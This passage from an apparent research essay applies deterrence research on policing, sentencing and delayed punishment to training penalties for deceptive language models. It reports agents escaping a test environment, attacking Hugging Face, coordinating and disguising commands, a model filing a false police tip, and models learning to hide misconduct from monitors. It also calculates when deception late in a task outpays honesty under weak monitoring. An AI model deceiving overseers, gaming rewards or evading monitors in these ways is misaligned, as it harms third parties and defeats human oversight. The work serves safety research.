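The argument works well for an agent with an explicit utility function, because a developer can add the sanction to that function. A language model has no such function to edit. Its training reward is explicit, but it lies outside the model and affects it through weight updates. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes building an "AI deterrence formula" into agents and punishing only the humans who fail to include it or who delegate carelessly. For a language model, the nearest equivalent may be a penalty in the training reward. The model would not need to understand sanctions, but the monitor would need to be good enough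 to penalize the right episodes.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual sanctions would influence AI agents much, because agents do not value money or freedom by default. Developers could try to give agents these interests, but an agent that valued its own money might put it before its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, which better motivation would not fix.

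Anchor's indifference to sanctions and the results for DeepSeek and Qwen fit this view. The results for GPT-5.6 and Kimi do not fit as well, since both models cheated less after a warning that threatened neither money nor freedom. Kolt's objection is also much weaker against weight updates, because they do not depend on what the model values. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who argue that a legal penalty can deter a robot only if the robot's algorithm includes the cost. A penalty in the training reward nearly meets that condition.

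A coding agent may report success by mistake because it assumes that code which runs without errors is correct. It does not know that its report is false, so the threat of a penalty gives it no reason to change the report. Penalizing such reports during training can still make them less likely, though it may not make the agent any better at the task.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch accept that legal punishment of AI could produce general deterrence. They reject such punishment on balance because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require, and prefer modest changes to the laws that apply to people. Neither objection applies to a developer who lowers a model's reward during training.

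Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, raise a different concern, which does apply to training. They reviewed AI incidents from 2026 and found nothing that matched classical deterrence, in which offenders anticipate a sanction, but did find partial signs that models respond to observation, though not always helpfully. For example, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers would not see its answers.

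Lemieux and Abouzeid consider a more useful comparison to be what criminologists call *restrictive deterrence*, in which offenders respond to the threat of punishment by changing how they offend, as when drug dealers learn to spot undercover police. They point to training experiments in which models penalized for visible signs of misconduct learned to hide the signs and continued the misconduct. They warn that Nerantzi and Sartor's approach could teach evasion if training penalties are the only sanction and are applied to the same signals that monitors rely on. They offer this as an analogy and don't claim that the same mechanism is at work in models and drug dealers.

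Threats can reduce misconduct, since GPT-5.6 and Kimi cheated less often in the reviewer experiment. When training updates the weights, the outcome depends on how well the monitor detects each form of deception. Take the earlier example in which honesty earns 1, detected deception earns −1 and d* is 1/3. If the monitor catches one form of deception 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the first earns −0.4 on average and the second earns 1.4. Training then discourages the first form and favours the second over honesty. If the monitor instead catches the second form half the time, that form's average reward falls to 0.5, and honesty earns more than either.

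## Likelihood of detection compared with size of penalty

A developer can make deception less profitable by catching more of it or by taking away more reward each time it is caught. In Becker's model, the two are equivalent for risk-neutral offenders if the expected fine stays the same. Research on people has mostly found that catching more offenders deters better than punishing them more severely, and an October 2026 experiment suggested the same for a language model in training. The causes probably differ, because most explanations of the human result concern what offenders know and expect, and weight updates don't depend on what the model knows or expects.

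### Police and the chance of arrest

Economists usually express these effects as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in crime for each 1% change in policing or punishment. If the elasticity is −0.5, hiring 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%.

Simple comparisons between cities cannot measure how much the certainty of punishment deters crime, because cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police. Durlauf and Nagin describe another flaw in early studies, which measured certainty as prison admissions divided by recorded crimes, and the crime rate as recorded crimes divided by population. An error in the count of crimes moves these two figures in opposite directions, so certainty can seem to deter crime even if it has no effect.

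Later work is more convincing. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary corrected for errors in the recorded number of police in American cities between 1960 and 2010. They estimated that the elasticity of crime with respect to police numbers was about −0.34 for violent crime and −0.17 for property crime.

Other researchers look for sudden changes in policing that were not caused by crime. Nagin reviews several in *Deterrence*. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed less. During terrorism alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime fell, though Durlauf and Nagin caution that criminals may have waited for the alerts to end. In a randomised experiment, doubling patrols at high-crime places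 reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of such patrols found significant reductions, with little sign that the crime had moved to nearby streets.

Nagin thinks that police deter mainly as *sentinels*, whose visible presence prevents offences. There is much less evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. This weakens the comparison with training, where a monitor usually examines an act after it has occurred. A monitor can act as a sentinel only if something in the model's context reveals the monitor, as the auditor warning did in Ozer and Nti's experiment. The Danish case is another reason for caution, because a false report is more like fraud than robbery.

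The probability of punishment is also the product of the probabilities of arrest, prosecution given arrest, conviction given prosecution, and sentencing given conviction. Nagin narrowed Beccaria's claim about the certainty of punishment to the certainty of arrest, because nearly all the evidence he reviewed concerns arrest. NIJ goes a little further and reports no evidence that deterrence increases when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely. This mostly reflects a lack of studies, as Durlauf and Nagin found little research on these later stages.

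People who are arrested can lose friends, reputation or a job even if no sentence follows, which is one reason to expect arrest to matter most. A flag on a training episode has no such side effects. Suppose a monitor examines 80% of deceptive episodes and recognises the deception in half of those, and half of its flags arrive in time to change the reward. The detection probability is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Doubling either the share of deceptions the monitor recognises or the share of flags that arrive in time would raise it to 40%.

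Tax audits resemble this situation more than police patrols do. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority audited a random half of them. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that an audit was certain and others that the chance was 50%. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither had a clear effect on income that employers and banks reported independently, because people already hid almost none of it. For a coding agent, the equivalent of this independent reporting would be a record of its commands that it cannot edit, which would make some false reports easy to catch without a closer audit.

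### Longer sentences

Studies of penalty severity have to separate deterrence from *incapacitation*, the crime that prison prevents by keeping offenders locked up. Under California's three-strikes law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any further felony. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared released prisoners who had two such convictions with others who had been tried for two such offences but convicted of a lesser offence in one case. Both groups were free, so incapacitation could not explain a difference between them.

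Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the longer sentence. But Lee and McCrary (2009) note in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* that the law at least quadrupled the expected sentence, which implies an elasticity of only about −0.07. Even that may overstate the effect, because the group with two strikes already had fewer previous arrests (an average of 7.6, compared with 8.5) and nearly all the reduction was in drug arrests. Arrests for the major crimes in the FBI's index were almost identical in the two groups.

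Lee and McCrary studied Florida, where offenders go to the adult courts from their 18th birthday and the expected sentence becomes about 230% longer. If longer sentences deter, offending should drop suddenly at that birthday, since little else about a person's life changes within a week. Among 64,073 young people with an arrest before the age of 17, the odds of an arrest for a serious crime fell by 1.8%. The drop was not statistically significant, and the data rule out one of 11% or more. Using a model of how offenders weigh the future, they conclude that the elasticity of offending with respect to sentence length is no stronger than −0.13. They suggest that young offenders think so little about the distant future that a long sentence seems barely worse than a short one. Alternatively, the change may have seemed small to the people it affected. In a national survey, the economist Randi Hjalmarsson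 found that reaching the age of majority raised young men's estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by only 5.2 percentage points.

The strongest evidence that severity deters crime comes from Italy. In August 2006 the government released almost 22,000 prisoners early. Anyone who offended again within five years would serve the rest of the original sentence on top of the new one, so two people with the same original sentence could face very different threats, depending on when they had entered prison. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each additional month of threatened prison reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, or 1.3%. The paper estimates an elasticity of −0.74 over seven months, ten times the figure for the three-strikes law.

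However, each month added to the threat was also a month the person had not spent in prison. If prison makes people more likely to offend, some of the improvement came from earlier release. Drago and colleagues attribute the effect to deterrence because the research they cite suggests time in prison does not increase reoffending, but other studies have found that it does. The threat was also unusually personal, because each prisoner knew exactly how many months were at stake. Even so, people with long original sentences did not appear to respond.

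Nagin reconciles most of these results by proposing that the first weeks or months of prison deter, but that adding years to an already long sentence deters very little more. In a New Jersey experiment consistent with this, probation officers made a credible threat of a short time in jail to people who had not paid court-ordered fines, and 39% then paid in full, compared with 13% of those on ordinary probation.

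These elasticities are not a like-for-like comparison of certainty and severity, because hiring 10% more police does not make arrest 10% more likely. Drago and colleagues' figure is also larger than either of Chalfin and McCrary's. The human evidence therefore supports the claim that increasing police presence reduces crime more reliably than lengthening sentences that are already long, but it does not show that a small, likely penalty always deters more than a large, unlikely one with the same expected value.

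The usual explanations for why harsher penalties do little to deter people do not carry over to weight updates. NIJ says that criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes, and Lee and McCrary point to impatience. A training algorithm applies the whole penalty whether or not the model knew about it, so the effect of severity has to be tested in training itself.

### An experiment with a fixed expected fine

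Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to answer ordinary requests and scored its answers with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which of two answers is better. This reward model was often wrong. To measure true quality, they used the average of two larger reward models, which they call the gold reward. They call the amount by which the smaller reward model overrates an answer *rent*, the economist's word for income that a firm gets from favourable regulation without producing anything in return.

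Some of this unearned reward came from deception. The cheap scorer gave higher scores to confident invented details than to admissions of uncertainty. When asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, the model invented details in 83% of its answers before reinforcement learning and 97% afterwards. But much of the unearned reward had nothing to do with false beliefs. Formatting, such as bullet points, accounted for about 35% of the increase. The experiment is therefore about audits of overrated answers in general. Wang and colleagues tested for invented details only in models trained without audits.

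An answer kept its score from the proxy scorer unless it was audited. An audited answer received the gold score instead, and if the proxy scorer had overrated it by more than a set tolerance, it also lost F points for each point of overrating above the tolerance. Wang and colleagues chose three combinations of audit probability and F: 2% with F = 50, 5% with F = 20, and 20% with F = 5. In each, the probability times F is 1, so Becker's model predicts equal deterrence.

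They trained three copies of the model for each combination. The gold reward was now part of training and was no longer a neutral measure, so two judge models from an unrelated family compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rate in the table is how often the judges preferred the trained model's answers. The last column gives the share of the rise in the proxy score that the gold score did not match.

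| Share of answers audited | F | Win rate | Unmatched share of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5%, without a fine | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 8.2%, chosen by a rule | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| All | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

With the expected fine held constant, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues decided before the experiment that an interval entirely above zero would count in favour of certainty, and that one entirely within 3 percentage points of zero would count as consistent with Becker.

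Nearly all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added only half a percentage point. The 5% condition gave the most improvement per audit, about 0.28 percentage points per thousand, compared with roughly 0.10 at 2% and 0.08 at 20%. The result is better evidence against very rare audits than for auditing as much as possible.

Rare, severe audits barely improved the win rate, but they halved the unmatched share of the rise, from 41% to 20%. A developer who cared only about unearned reward might count that as a success. But the gold reward was part of what training optimised, so this measure makes every audited model look better than it is. The judges' preferences are more independent, but they measure the general quality of answers, not deception.

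The expected fine was equal in all three conditions, but the whole expected penalty was not, because an audited answer also lost the unearned part of its score. Suppose an answer is already past the tolerance and the cheap scorer overrates it by one more point. With audit probability p, the answer gains a point if no audit happens and loses F if one does, so on average it gains

(1 − p) × 1 − p × F = −p

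since p × F is 1. The extra point therefore loses 0.02 on average with 2% audits, 0.05 with 5% and 0.20 with 20%. All three conditions sit just on the honest side of break-even, and frequent audits sit further from it.

This difference probably explains little of the jump between 2% and 5%, where it is only 0.03. Wang and colleagues also ran a control with 5% audits and no fine, in which overrated answers lost only their unearned score. An extra point still gained 0.95 on average in this control, a whole point more than with the fine, but the win rate was only 2.9 percentage points lower. Severity still helped, since audits alone improved the win rate by 1.4 percentage points over training without audits, while audits with the fine improved it by 4.3.

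### Random and targeted audits

The rule-based audits in the table used a second inexpensive scorer, built from a Llama model. The developers audited an answer whenever the main scorer's rating exceeded the second scorer's by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of the original model's answers for audit, but the two scorers' ratings diverged further as training went on, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

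The targeted audits produced the highest win rate of any partial auditing, 73.1%, but were no more efficient per audit than random ones. They improved the win rate by 0.26 percentage points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits. Their 2.3-point lead over random audits at 5% could also be due to chance, since its interval includes zero.

A policy can also learn to stay just on the safe side of a fixed rule. Tax economists look for this by counting how many people report incomes just below a point where the rules become stricter. An unusual cluster there, called *bunching*, suggests that people are adjusting their reports to the rule. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the disagreement between the two scorers. With targeted audits, there were 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict. With random audits, which have no threshold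 to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero, so the evidence is only preliminary. The audit rate also rose during training, so the model did not avoid audits on a large scale.

Weight updates can produce bunching even if the model does not know the rule, because answers just above the threshold tend to lose reward and answers just below it keep theirs.

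The experiment's main limitation is its small scale. The trained models and proxy scorers had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the audit comparison used a single pairing of model and scorer, with only two or three training runs per condition. Answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the experiment did not test long tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested only one expected fine, and they designed every audit to reveal the gold score. A larger model that can vary how it deceives might respond differently to these audits.

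### Why a rare, large fine makes training noisy

Wang and colleagues attribute part of their result to noise in the updates. An answer that exceeds the tolerance by one point has an expected fine of 1 in all three conditions, but the actual fine is either 0 or F, with a standard deviation of √(1/p − 1). That is 7.0 with 2% audits, 4.4 with 5% and 2.0 with 20%. Training would need about twelve times as many answers at 2% as at 20% to estimate the average fine equally well.

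Each update in the experiment used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 requests. The tolerance was set so that about a tenth of the original model's answers exceeded it. Early in training, therefore, about one answer per update was fined at an audit rate of 2%, and about ten were fined at 20%.

The training algorithm, RLOO, sets each answer's advantage to its reward minus the average reward of the other answers to the same request. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose eight answers would each have scored 1, but one is half a point over the tolerance and is fined 25. Its advantage is −25, and each of the other seven gets +3.6. If some of those seven are just as overrated but were not audited, the update strongly reinforces them too. With F at 5, the fine would be 2.5 and the other seven would each get only +0.36.

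The most extreme advantage in the experiment was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. At 2%, a few fined answers dominated each update, and differences in quality among the rest had little influence. The errors would average out over enough updates, but the policy changes in the meantime. This would explain why rare, severe audits reduced unearned reward without producing answers that the judges liked much better. None of the conditions isolates the effect of noise, so how much it contributed to the result is uncertain.

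A developer could limit the noise by capping the advantage of any one answer, but a cap also removes most of a rare penalty. With an audit probability of 2% and a cap of −5, the average penalty applied to an overrated answer is at most 0.1, however large the nominal penalty is.

### How GRPO caps a fine

The earlier Lua example showed that GRPO has a built-in cap of this kind because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The advantage formula gives the cap for any group size. This is a calculation, not a published finding. Wang and colleagues could not have observed the effect because they trained without this division.

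Take a group of G attempts that would all have earned the same reward, r. The monitor catches one of them, and the developer reduces its reward by K. The group's mean is then r − K/G, so the caught attempt lies below the mean by

K × (G − 1) / G

and the standard deviation of the group is

K × √(G − 1) / G

Dividing the first by the second, with a minus sign because the attempt is below the mean, gives the advantage:

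A = −√(G − 1)

K cancels out. With eight attempts, the caught attempt's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the developer deducts a hundredth of a point or a thousand points, and the other seven get +0.38 each. With 64 attempts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, the caught attempt gets −7.94. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of G, which changes the figure for eight attempts to −2.47, but K still cancels out.

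In a group of G attempts, no attempt's advantage can be lower than −√(G − 1). When the honest rewards vary, a larger penalty only moves the caught attempt's advantage closer to that limit.

In a group where an undetected deception earns the same as everything else, an attempt that escapes detection gets an advantage of zero and one that is caught gets −2.65, whatever the size of the fine. The average push against deception is therefore 2.65 times the detection probability, which is 0.05 at a probability of 2% and 0.53 at 20%. Making the fine ten times larger has no effect on this push, so it can't make up for a tenfold drop in detection as it would in Becker's trade-off.

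The cap matters even more on a task that the model cannot solve. In the earlier group of seven admitted failures and one false report, the false report gets +2.65 if it goes undetected, and −2.65 if the monitor catches it and the developer imposes any fine. These cancel on average only if the monitor catches half of such reports, so the break-even detection probability is 1/2 whatever the size of the fine. A calculation based only on average rewards would put it at 1/5 for a fine of 4.

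Fines also lose force as deception becomes common. If k of the G attempts receive the same fine and the rest earn equal rewards, each fined attempt gets

A = −√((G − k) / k)

With eight attempts, the advantage of each fined attempt is −1.73 when two are fined, −1 when four are and −0.38 when seven are. In the last case, most of the signal comes from the single honest attempt, which gets +2.65. If all eight make the same false report and the monitor catches every one, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal against deception, however large the fine.

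## Swift punishment and the cost of correcting a model late

The calculations so far assume that a penalty arrives before the training algorithm uses the reward. In practice, a developer may find the deception much later.

A late punishment is likely to be less effective than a prompt one, for several reasons. People are impatient, so a distant loss matters less to them. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $100 fine due in one year as a loss of about $91, and the same fine due in ten years as a loss of about $39. Beccaria argued that a long delay weakens the mental link between the crime and its punishment. An offender who stays free in the meantime can also enjoy the proceeds and offend again.

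The argument from impatience is inconclusive because, in theory, delay could either weaken or strengthen deterrence. Nagin points out that delay is clearly an advantage to the offender only when the punishment is a fine. A person facing prison may rationally want to get it over with. *Dreading delayed punishment* found that young adults strongly and consistently preferred immediate hypothetical sanctions to delayed ones. If waiting is itself unpleasant, delay makes the punishment worse for the offender and could improve deterrence.

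### Probation, speeding tickets and a card game

The best-known test of swift punishment is HOPE, a probation programme that Judge Steven Alm started in Hawaii in 2004 for drug users and others at high risk of reoffending. On ordinary probation, people took a scheduled drug test about once a month, and violations could accumulate for a long time before a judge sent anyone to prison. HOPE tested people about six times a month on random days. Every detected violation led to a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically to a few days in jail.

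*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated Hawaii's HOPE programme, partly through a randomised trial. *Hawaii HOPE* (Bulman) gives the trial's one-year results. The rate of new arrests was 21% in the HOPE group and 47% in the control group, and the rate of positive drug tests was 13% in the HOPE group and 46% in the control group. HOPE participants also received about half as many days of incarceration, 138 compared with 267.

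These effects are large, but swiftness may not have caused them. Dušek and Traxler (2024) note in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* that HOPE changed the severity, certainty and swiftness of punishment together. Six random tests a month catch far more drug use than one scheduled test, so much of the improvement could have come from a higher detection probability. Hawken and Kleiman also warned that a less skilfully run copy of the programme might not do as well.

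Pamela Lattimore and colleagues tested HOPE again with 1,504 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), concludes that HOPE worked as well as ordinary probation but no better, and that its median cost over six months was higher. HOPE did not reduce arrests overall.

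CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime programmes, classes this version of HOPE as ineffective. The one success it reports is that, among the 149 people who took a drug test at the follow-up interview, those in HOPE had lower odds of testing positive. HOPE participants had more recorded violations, perhaps because their probation officers checked more often. Some sites were slow to hold hearings, so defenders of swift punishment can partly blame the delays. But every site met the evaluators' 60% standard on at least nine of the programme's eleven elements, so poor implementation does not easily explain the result.

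Dušek and Traxler varied the delay before punishment while changing little else, in a study of speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. When the cameras first came into use, missing approvals and a shortage of staff held up some tickets for up to three months. Later, the researchers had the town's software randomise the order in which staff processed tickets, so some drivers got theirs within days and others waited weeks. The fines were the same in both cases.

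Drivers slowed down as soon as a ticket arrived, and the share of trips above the speed limit fell by 34% to 44%. Delay did not reliably change the size of this drop. The criminologists and economists whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed had predicted, on average, that a ticket sent within four days would reduce the speeding rate by 15.6 percentage points and a delayed one by only 6.6. Delay did reduce prompt payment of the fines by 7% to 9%, possibly because a late ticket made the authority look disorganised.

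Swift tickets still had the advantage of correcting drivers sooner, because drivers kept speeding until they received a ticket. By the fourteenth week, when everyone had received one, the groups drove alike, so the delay had postponed the correction without weakening the punishment.

*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment that separated the wait for a verdict from the wait for punishment. Its 296 participants guessed which of 32 cards a computer had drawn, earning 10 units for a right guess and 4 for a wrong one. In four of the 28 rounds, they could cheat by looking at the card. Cheaters had a 25% chance of being caught, fined 10 units and suspended for one round. Cheating still had the higher expected payoff, because the break-even detection probability under the earlier formula was about 41%. The table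 shows how often people cheated under each timing.

| Verdict | Punishment | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Next round | 38.2% |
| Immediate | Two rounds later than that | 53.2% |
| After two rounds | Next round after the verdict | 50.4% |
| After two rounds | Two rounds later than that | 37.5% |

Cheating was least common when everything happened immediately and when everything happened late. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that the dread of waiting for a verdict can make up for a delay in punishment. The third row doesn't fit this explanation very well, because people there faced the same uncertainty and cheated about half the time. However, its differences from the first and last rows are only marginally significant. The delays also lasted only a few rounds of a 45-minute session, and everybody collected their money at the end, so the experiment provides little evidence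 about delays of weeks.

Overall, the human evidence weakly supports the idea that swiftness makes each punishment more effective. The speeding study is the most relevant because it varied delay in a real enforcement system and found a drawback of delay that doesn't depend on psychology.

### What delayed shocks do to rats

Animal experiments support Beccaria's idea more strongly. In 1967 the psychologists David Camp, George Raymond and Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and then punished the presses with electric shocks, some immediate and some up to 30 seconds late. The longer the delay, the less the shocks suppressed the pressing. In *Punishment*, Cohen (1968) delayed shocks by up to 28 seconds and also varied their strength, to examine how delay and strength together make a rewarded response rarer and slower.

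More recent studies support this. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, rats chose a punished reward more often as the delay before the shock grew. *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* reports that rats tolerated stronger shocks when the shocks were delayed, and that the rats least affected by immediate punishment discounted future punishment the most.

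A signal between an act and its delayed punishment can make the punishment more effective. In one experiment, shocks delayed by 24 seconds were less effective at turning rats away from a preferred bar, but a signal between the press and the shock restored almost the full effect. People may not need such a signal. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 167 participants clicked on planets in a computer game, and a longer gap between a click and the cue linked to punishment did not significantly change how well they avoided the punished planet.

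In some ways, a policy in training is more like the rat than like Becker's offender. The rat presses the lever, something follows, and it then presses more or less often. It hasn't been told about a penalty and doesn't calculate whether to risk one. A policy-gradient update also changes behaviour through consequences that have already occurred, and most of the change comes from repetition. Dread, which may explain the last row of the card-game table, has no counterpart in the update.

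The likeness breaks down over memory. A rat has to connect a shock with something it did half a minute and several actions ago. A training algorithm has the whole episode on file and applies the reward to exactly the actions that the episode contains. If the monitor flags an episode a day after it ended, and the algorithm has not yet used the reward, the penalty has its full force. (Delay inside a long episode is a different problem, because the evidence may disappear before the episode ends.)

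In training, then, the effect of delay should look more like a step than like the gradual decline seen in the rats. A late flag deters as well as an early one if it arrives within the *detection window*, the period in which discovery can still change the reward used for training. Once the algorithm has used the reward, the deception has already become more likely, and the flag can at best start a correction. Until then, the policy is like the Czech driver whose ticket is still in the backlog, except that the driver merely carried on as before, whereas each update makes the policy more likely to deceive.

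### Delay counted in updates

The growth of an undetected behaviour is easiest to follow in *log-odds*. If a behaviour occurs with probability p, its log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, and 50% to log-odds of 0. Suppose that deception begins at 1% of episodes, and that each update in which it goes undetected raises its log-odds by 0.05. After n updates its probability is

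p = 1 / (1 + e^(4.6 − 0.05n))

After 100 updates the log-odds are about 0.4 and the probability is 60%. The last column of the table assumes 500 episodes per update.

| Updates before discovery | Share of episodes that are deceptive | Deceptive episodes so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 25 | 3% | 240 |
| 50 | 11% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 60% | 8,900 |
| 150 | 95% | 29,000 |

Finding the deception after 50 updates instead of 100 prevents almost 90% of the deceptive episodes. Little deception seems to occur in the first 25 updates, when the problem is easiest to fix but also hardest to notice.

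In Hochberg's model of training, when two behaviours compete and their rewards stay fixed, the log-odds of the better-rewarded one rise at a constant rate. The rate is proportional to the difference in their average rewards, so we can estimate how long a correction takes. In the earlier case, honest work earns 1, undetected deception 2 and detected deception −1. Without a monitor, deception earns 1 more than honest work, and its log-odds rise by 0.05 per update. With detection probability d, the difference is 1 − 3d. A monitor that catches half of all deceptions changes the difference to −0.5, so the log-odds fall by 0.025 per update, and undoing 100 unmonitored updates takes another 200. With a perfect monitor it takes 50, and with one that catches 40%, which is still above the break-even point of 1/3, it takes 500.

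A weak monitor that starts late therefore eventually makes honesty earn more reward than deception, but the model keeps deceiving for much of the time before then.

Real training will not follow this curve exactly. Hochberg notes that under a standard policy-gradient method, rare actions spread more slowly than in the basic model. With only two possible behaviours, the average change in log-odds per update is proportional to p(1 − p), because the algorithm learns only from behaviours it samples. This change is 25 times larger when p is 50% than when it is 1%. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which reduces the ratio to about 5 in large groups if all deceptive attempts earn one reward and all honest attempts another. With either method, deception stays rare for longer and then spreads faster than in the table. The same factor slows the correction of a model that deceives almost every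 time, because few honest attempts remain for the algorithm to reinforce.

A developer can avoid the slow correction by restoring a copy of the model saved before the behaviour spread. This discards whatever else the model has learned since. It also leaves the original 1% in place, so the behaviour will spread again unless the developer first repairs the monitor or the reward.

The developer could instead hold back every reward until an audit finishes 100 updates later. Nothing would reinforce the deception while the audits are pending, so its rate would stay at 1%. In the time it takes to generate the episodes for 100 updates, the model would produce about 500 deceptive episodes instead of 8,900, but it would also learn nothing useful.

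The mathematics of delayed feedback gives some idea of how much a learner loses by waiting. In 2013 the computer scientists Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári studied algorithms that choose repeatedly among options with delayed results. They measured *regret*, which is how much less total reward a learner gets than if it had always chosen the best single option. If each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, delay only adds an amount of regret that depends on how many results are outstanding at once. This amount does not keep growing as learning goes on, so it matters less and less over a long run.

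If the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, delay multiplies the bound on regret instead. If an algorithm's regret normally grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a delay of 99 rounds multiplies the bound by √100, or 10. Training on a stable set of tasks with a reliable scorer looks more like the first case, but it moves towards the second if the tasks, the monitor or the model's ways of deceiving keep changing.

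The theory assumes that feedback is late but correct. An undetected deception promptly gives the algorithm a wrong reward, which may never be corrected. The result of Joulani and colleagues therefore describes the performance lost by holding rewards back until someone has checked them. It doesn't cover the damage from training on false rewards first, which is much larger in the example.

### Late discovery at OpenAI and Anthropic

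The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how late a developer can learn what its own agents are doing. Hochberg's account draws on OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions and details of the scorer. OpenAI realised the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face had publicly announced the incident.

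About 1,200 agents used a message board inside OpenAI, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. Some agents tried to falsify the record, and they disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs available to its graders and monitors. On that account, missing evidence doesn't explain the delay, because the logs existed and nobody had recognised what they showed.

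OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents. According to Hochberg, improvised communication channels arose during that training, and the training reinforced them. Hochberg says this selection may have shaped how the agents coordinated in July. Such a channel is not deceptive in itself, but its reinforcement is an example of the process in the table, in which updates strengthen a behaviour that arises by chance and helps to earn reward.

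The break-in happened in an evaluation, where rewards do not update the model, so it is a case of late discovery and not evidence that a training penalty failed. Honest work was also unlikely to succeed. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. If ExploitGym had been a training environment whose only penalty for detected cheating was to withhold the reward, d* on those tasks would have been close to 1.

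Anthropic took longer to discover a much smaller incident. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in an October report on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Neither delay happened during a training run, but both can be converted into updates. Suppose a run makes one update an hour, and each update raises the log-odds of an undetected behaviour by 0.05. Over the five days of messages before the Hugging Face attack came to light, a behaviour that began in 1% of episodes would spread to 80%. It would pass 99% after 184 updates, or just under eight days. A two-month delay would allow more than a thousand further updates after that.

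## How long tasks change the chance of being caught in time

The earlier calculations gave every deception the same detection probability, but in a long task that probability depends on when in the episode the deception happens. A false claim at step 5 may be followed by hundreds of steps in which something could expose it, while almost no steps remain after a false claim in the final report.

### The detection window

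Suppose an agent deceives its overseer at one step. At each later step there is a chance h that something exposes the deception, such as a failing test, a contradiction in the log or a spot check by the monitor. The deception escapes notice for one step with probability 1 − h. If the chances at different steps are independent, it escapes notice for W steps with probability (1 − h)^W, so the detection probability is

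d = 1 − (1 − h)^W

Here W is the length of the detection window in steps. If the developer fixes the reward when the episode ends, W is the number of steps left.

The table applies the formula to a 200-step task with h = 1%. The last column uses the rewards from the earlier example, in which honesty earns 1, undetected deception 2 and detected deception −1.

| Step of the deception | Steps left | Detection probability | Average reward for deceiving |
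| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 150 | 78% | −0.34 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 0.10 |
| 150 | 50 | 39% | 0.82 |
| 159 | 41 | 34% | 0.99 |
| 190 | 10 | 10% | 1.71 |

With these rewards, the break-even detection probability d* is 1/3, and a deception's chance of being caught reaches that level after 41 further steps. Deceiving therefore earns more than honesty from step 160 onwards. On the harder task from the same example, where honest work earns only 0.1 and d* is 0.63, reaching d* takes 100 further steps, so deceiving earns more than honesty anywhere in the second half of the task.

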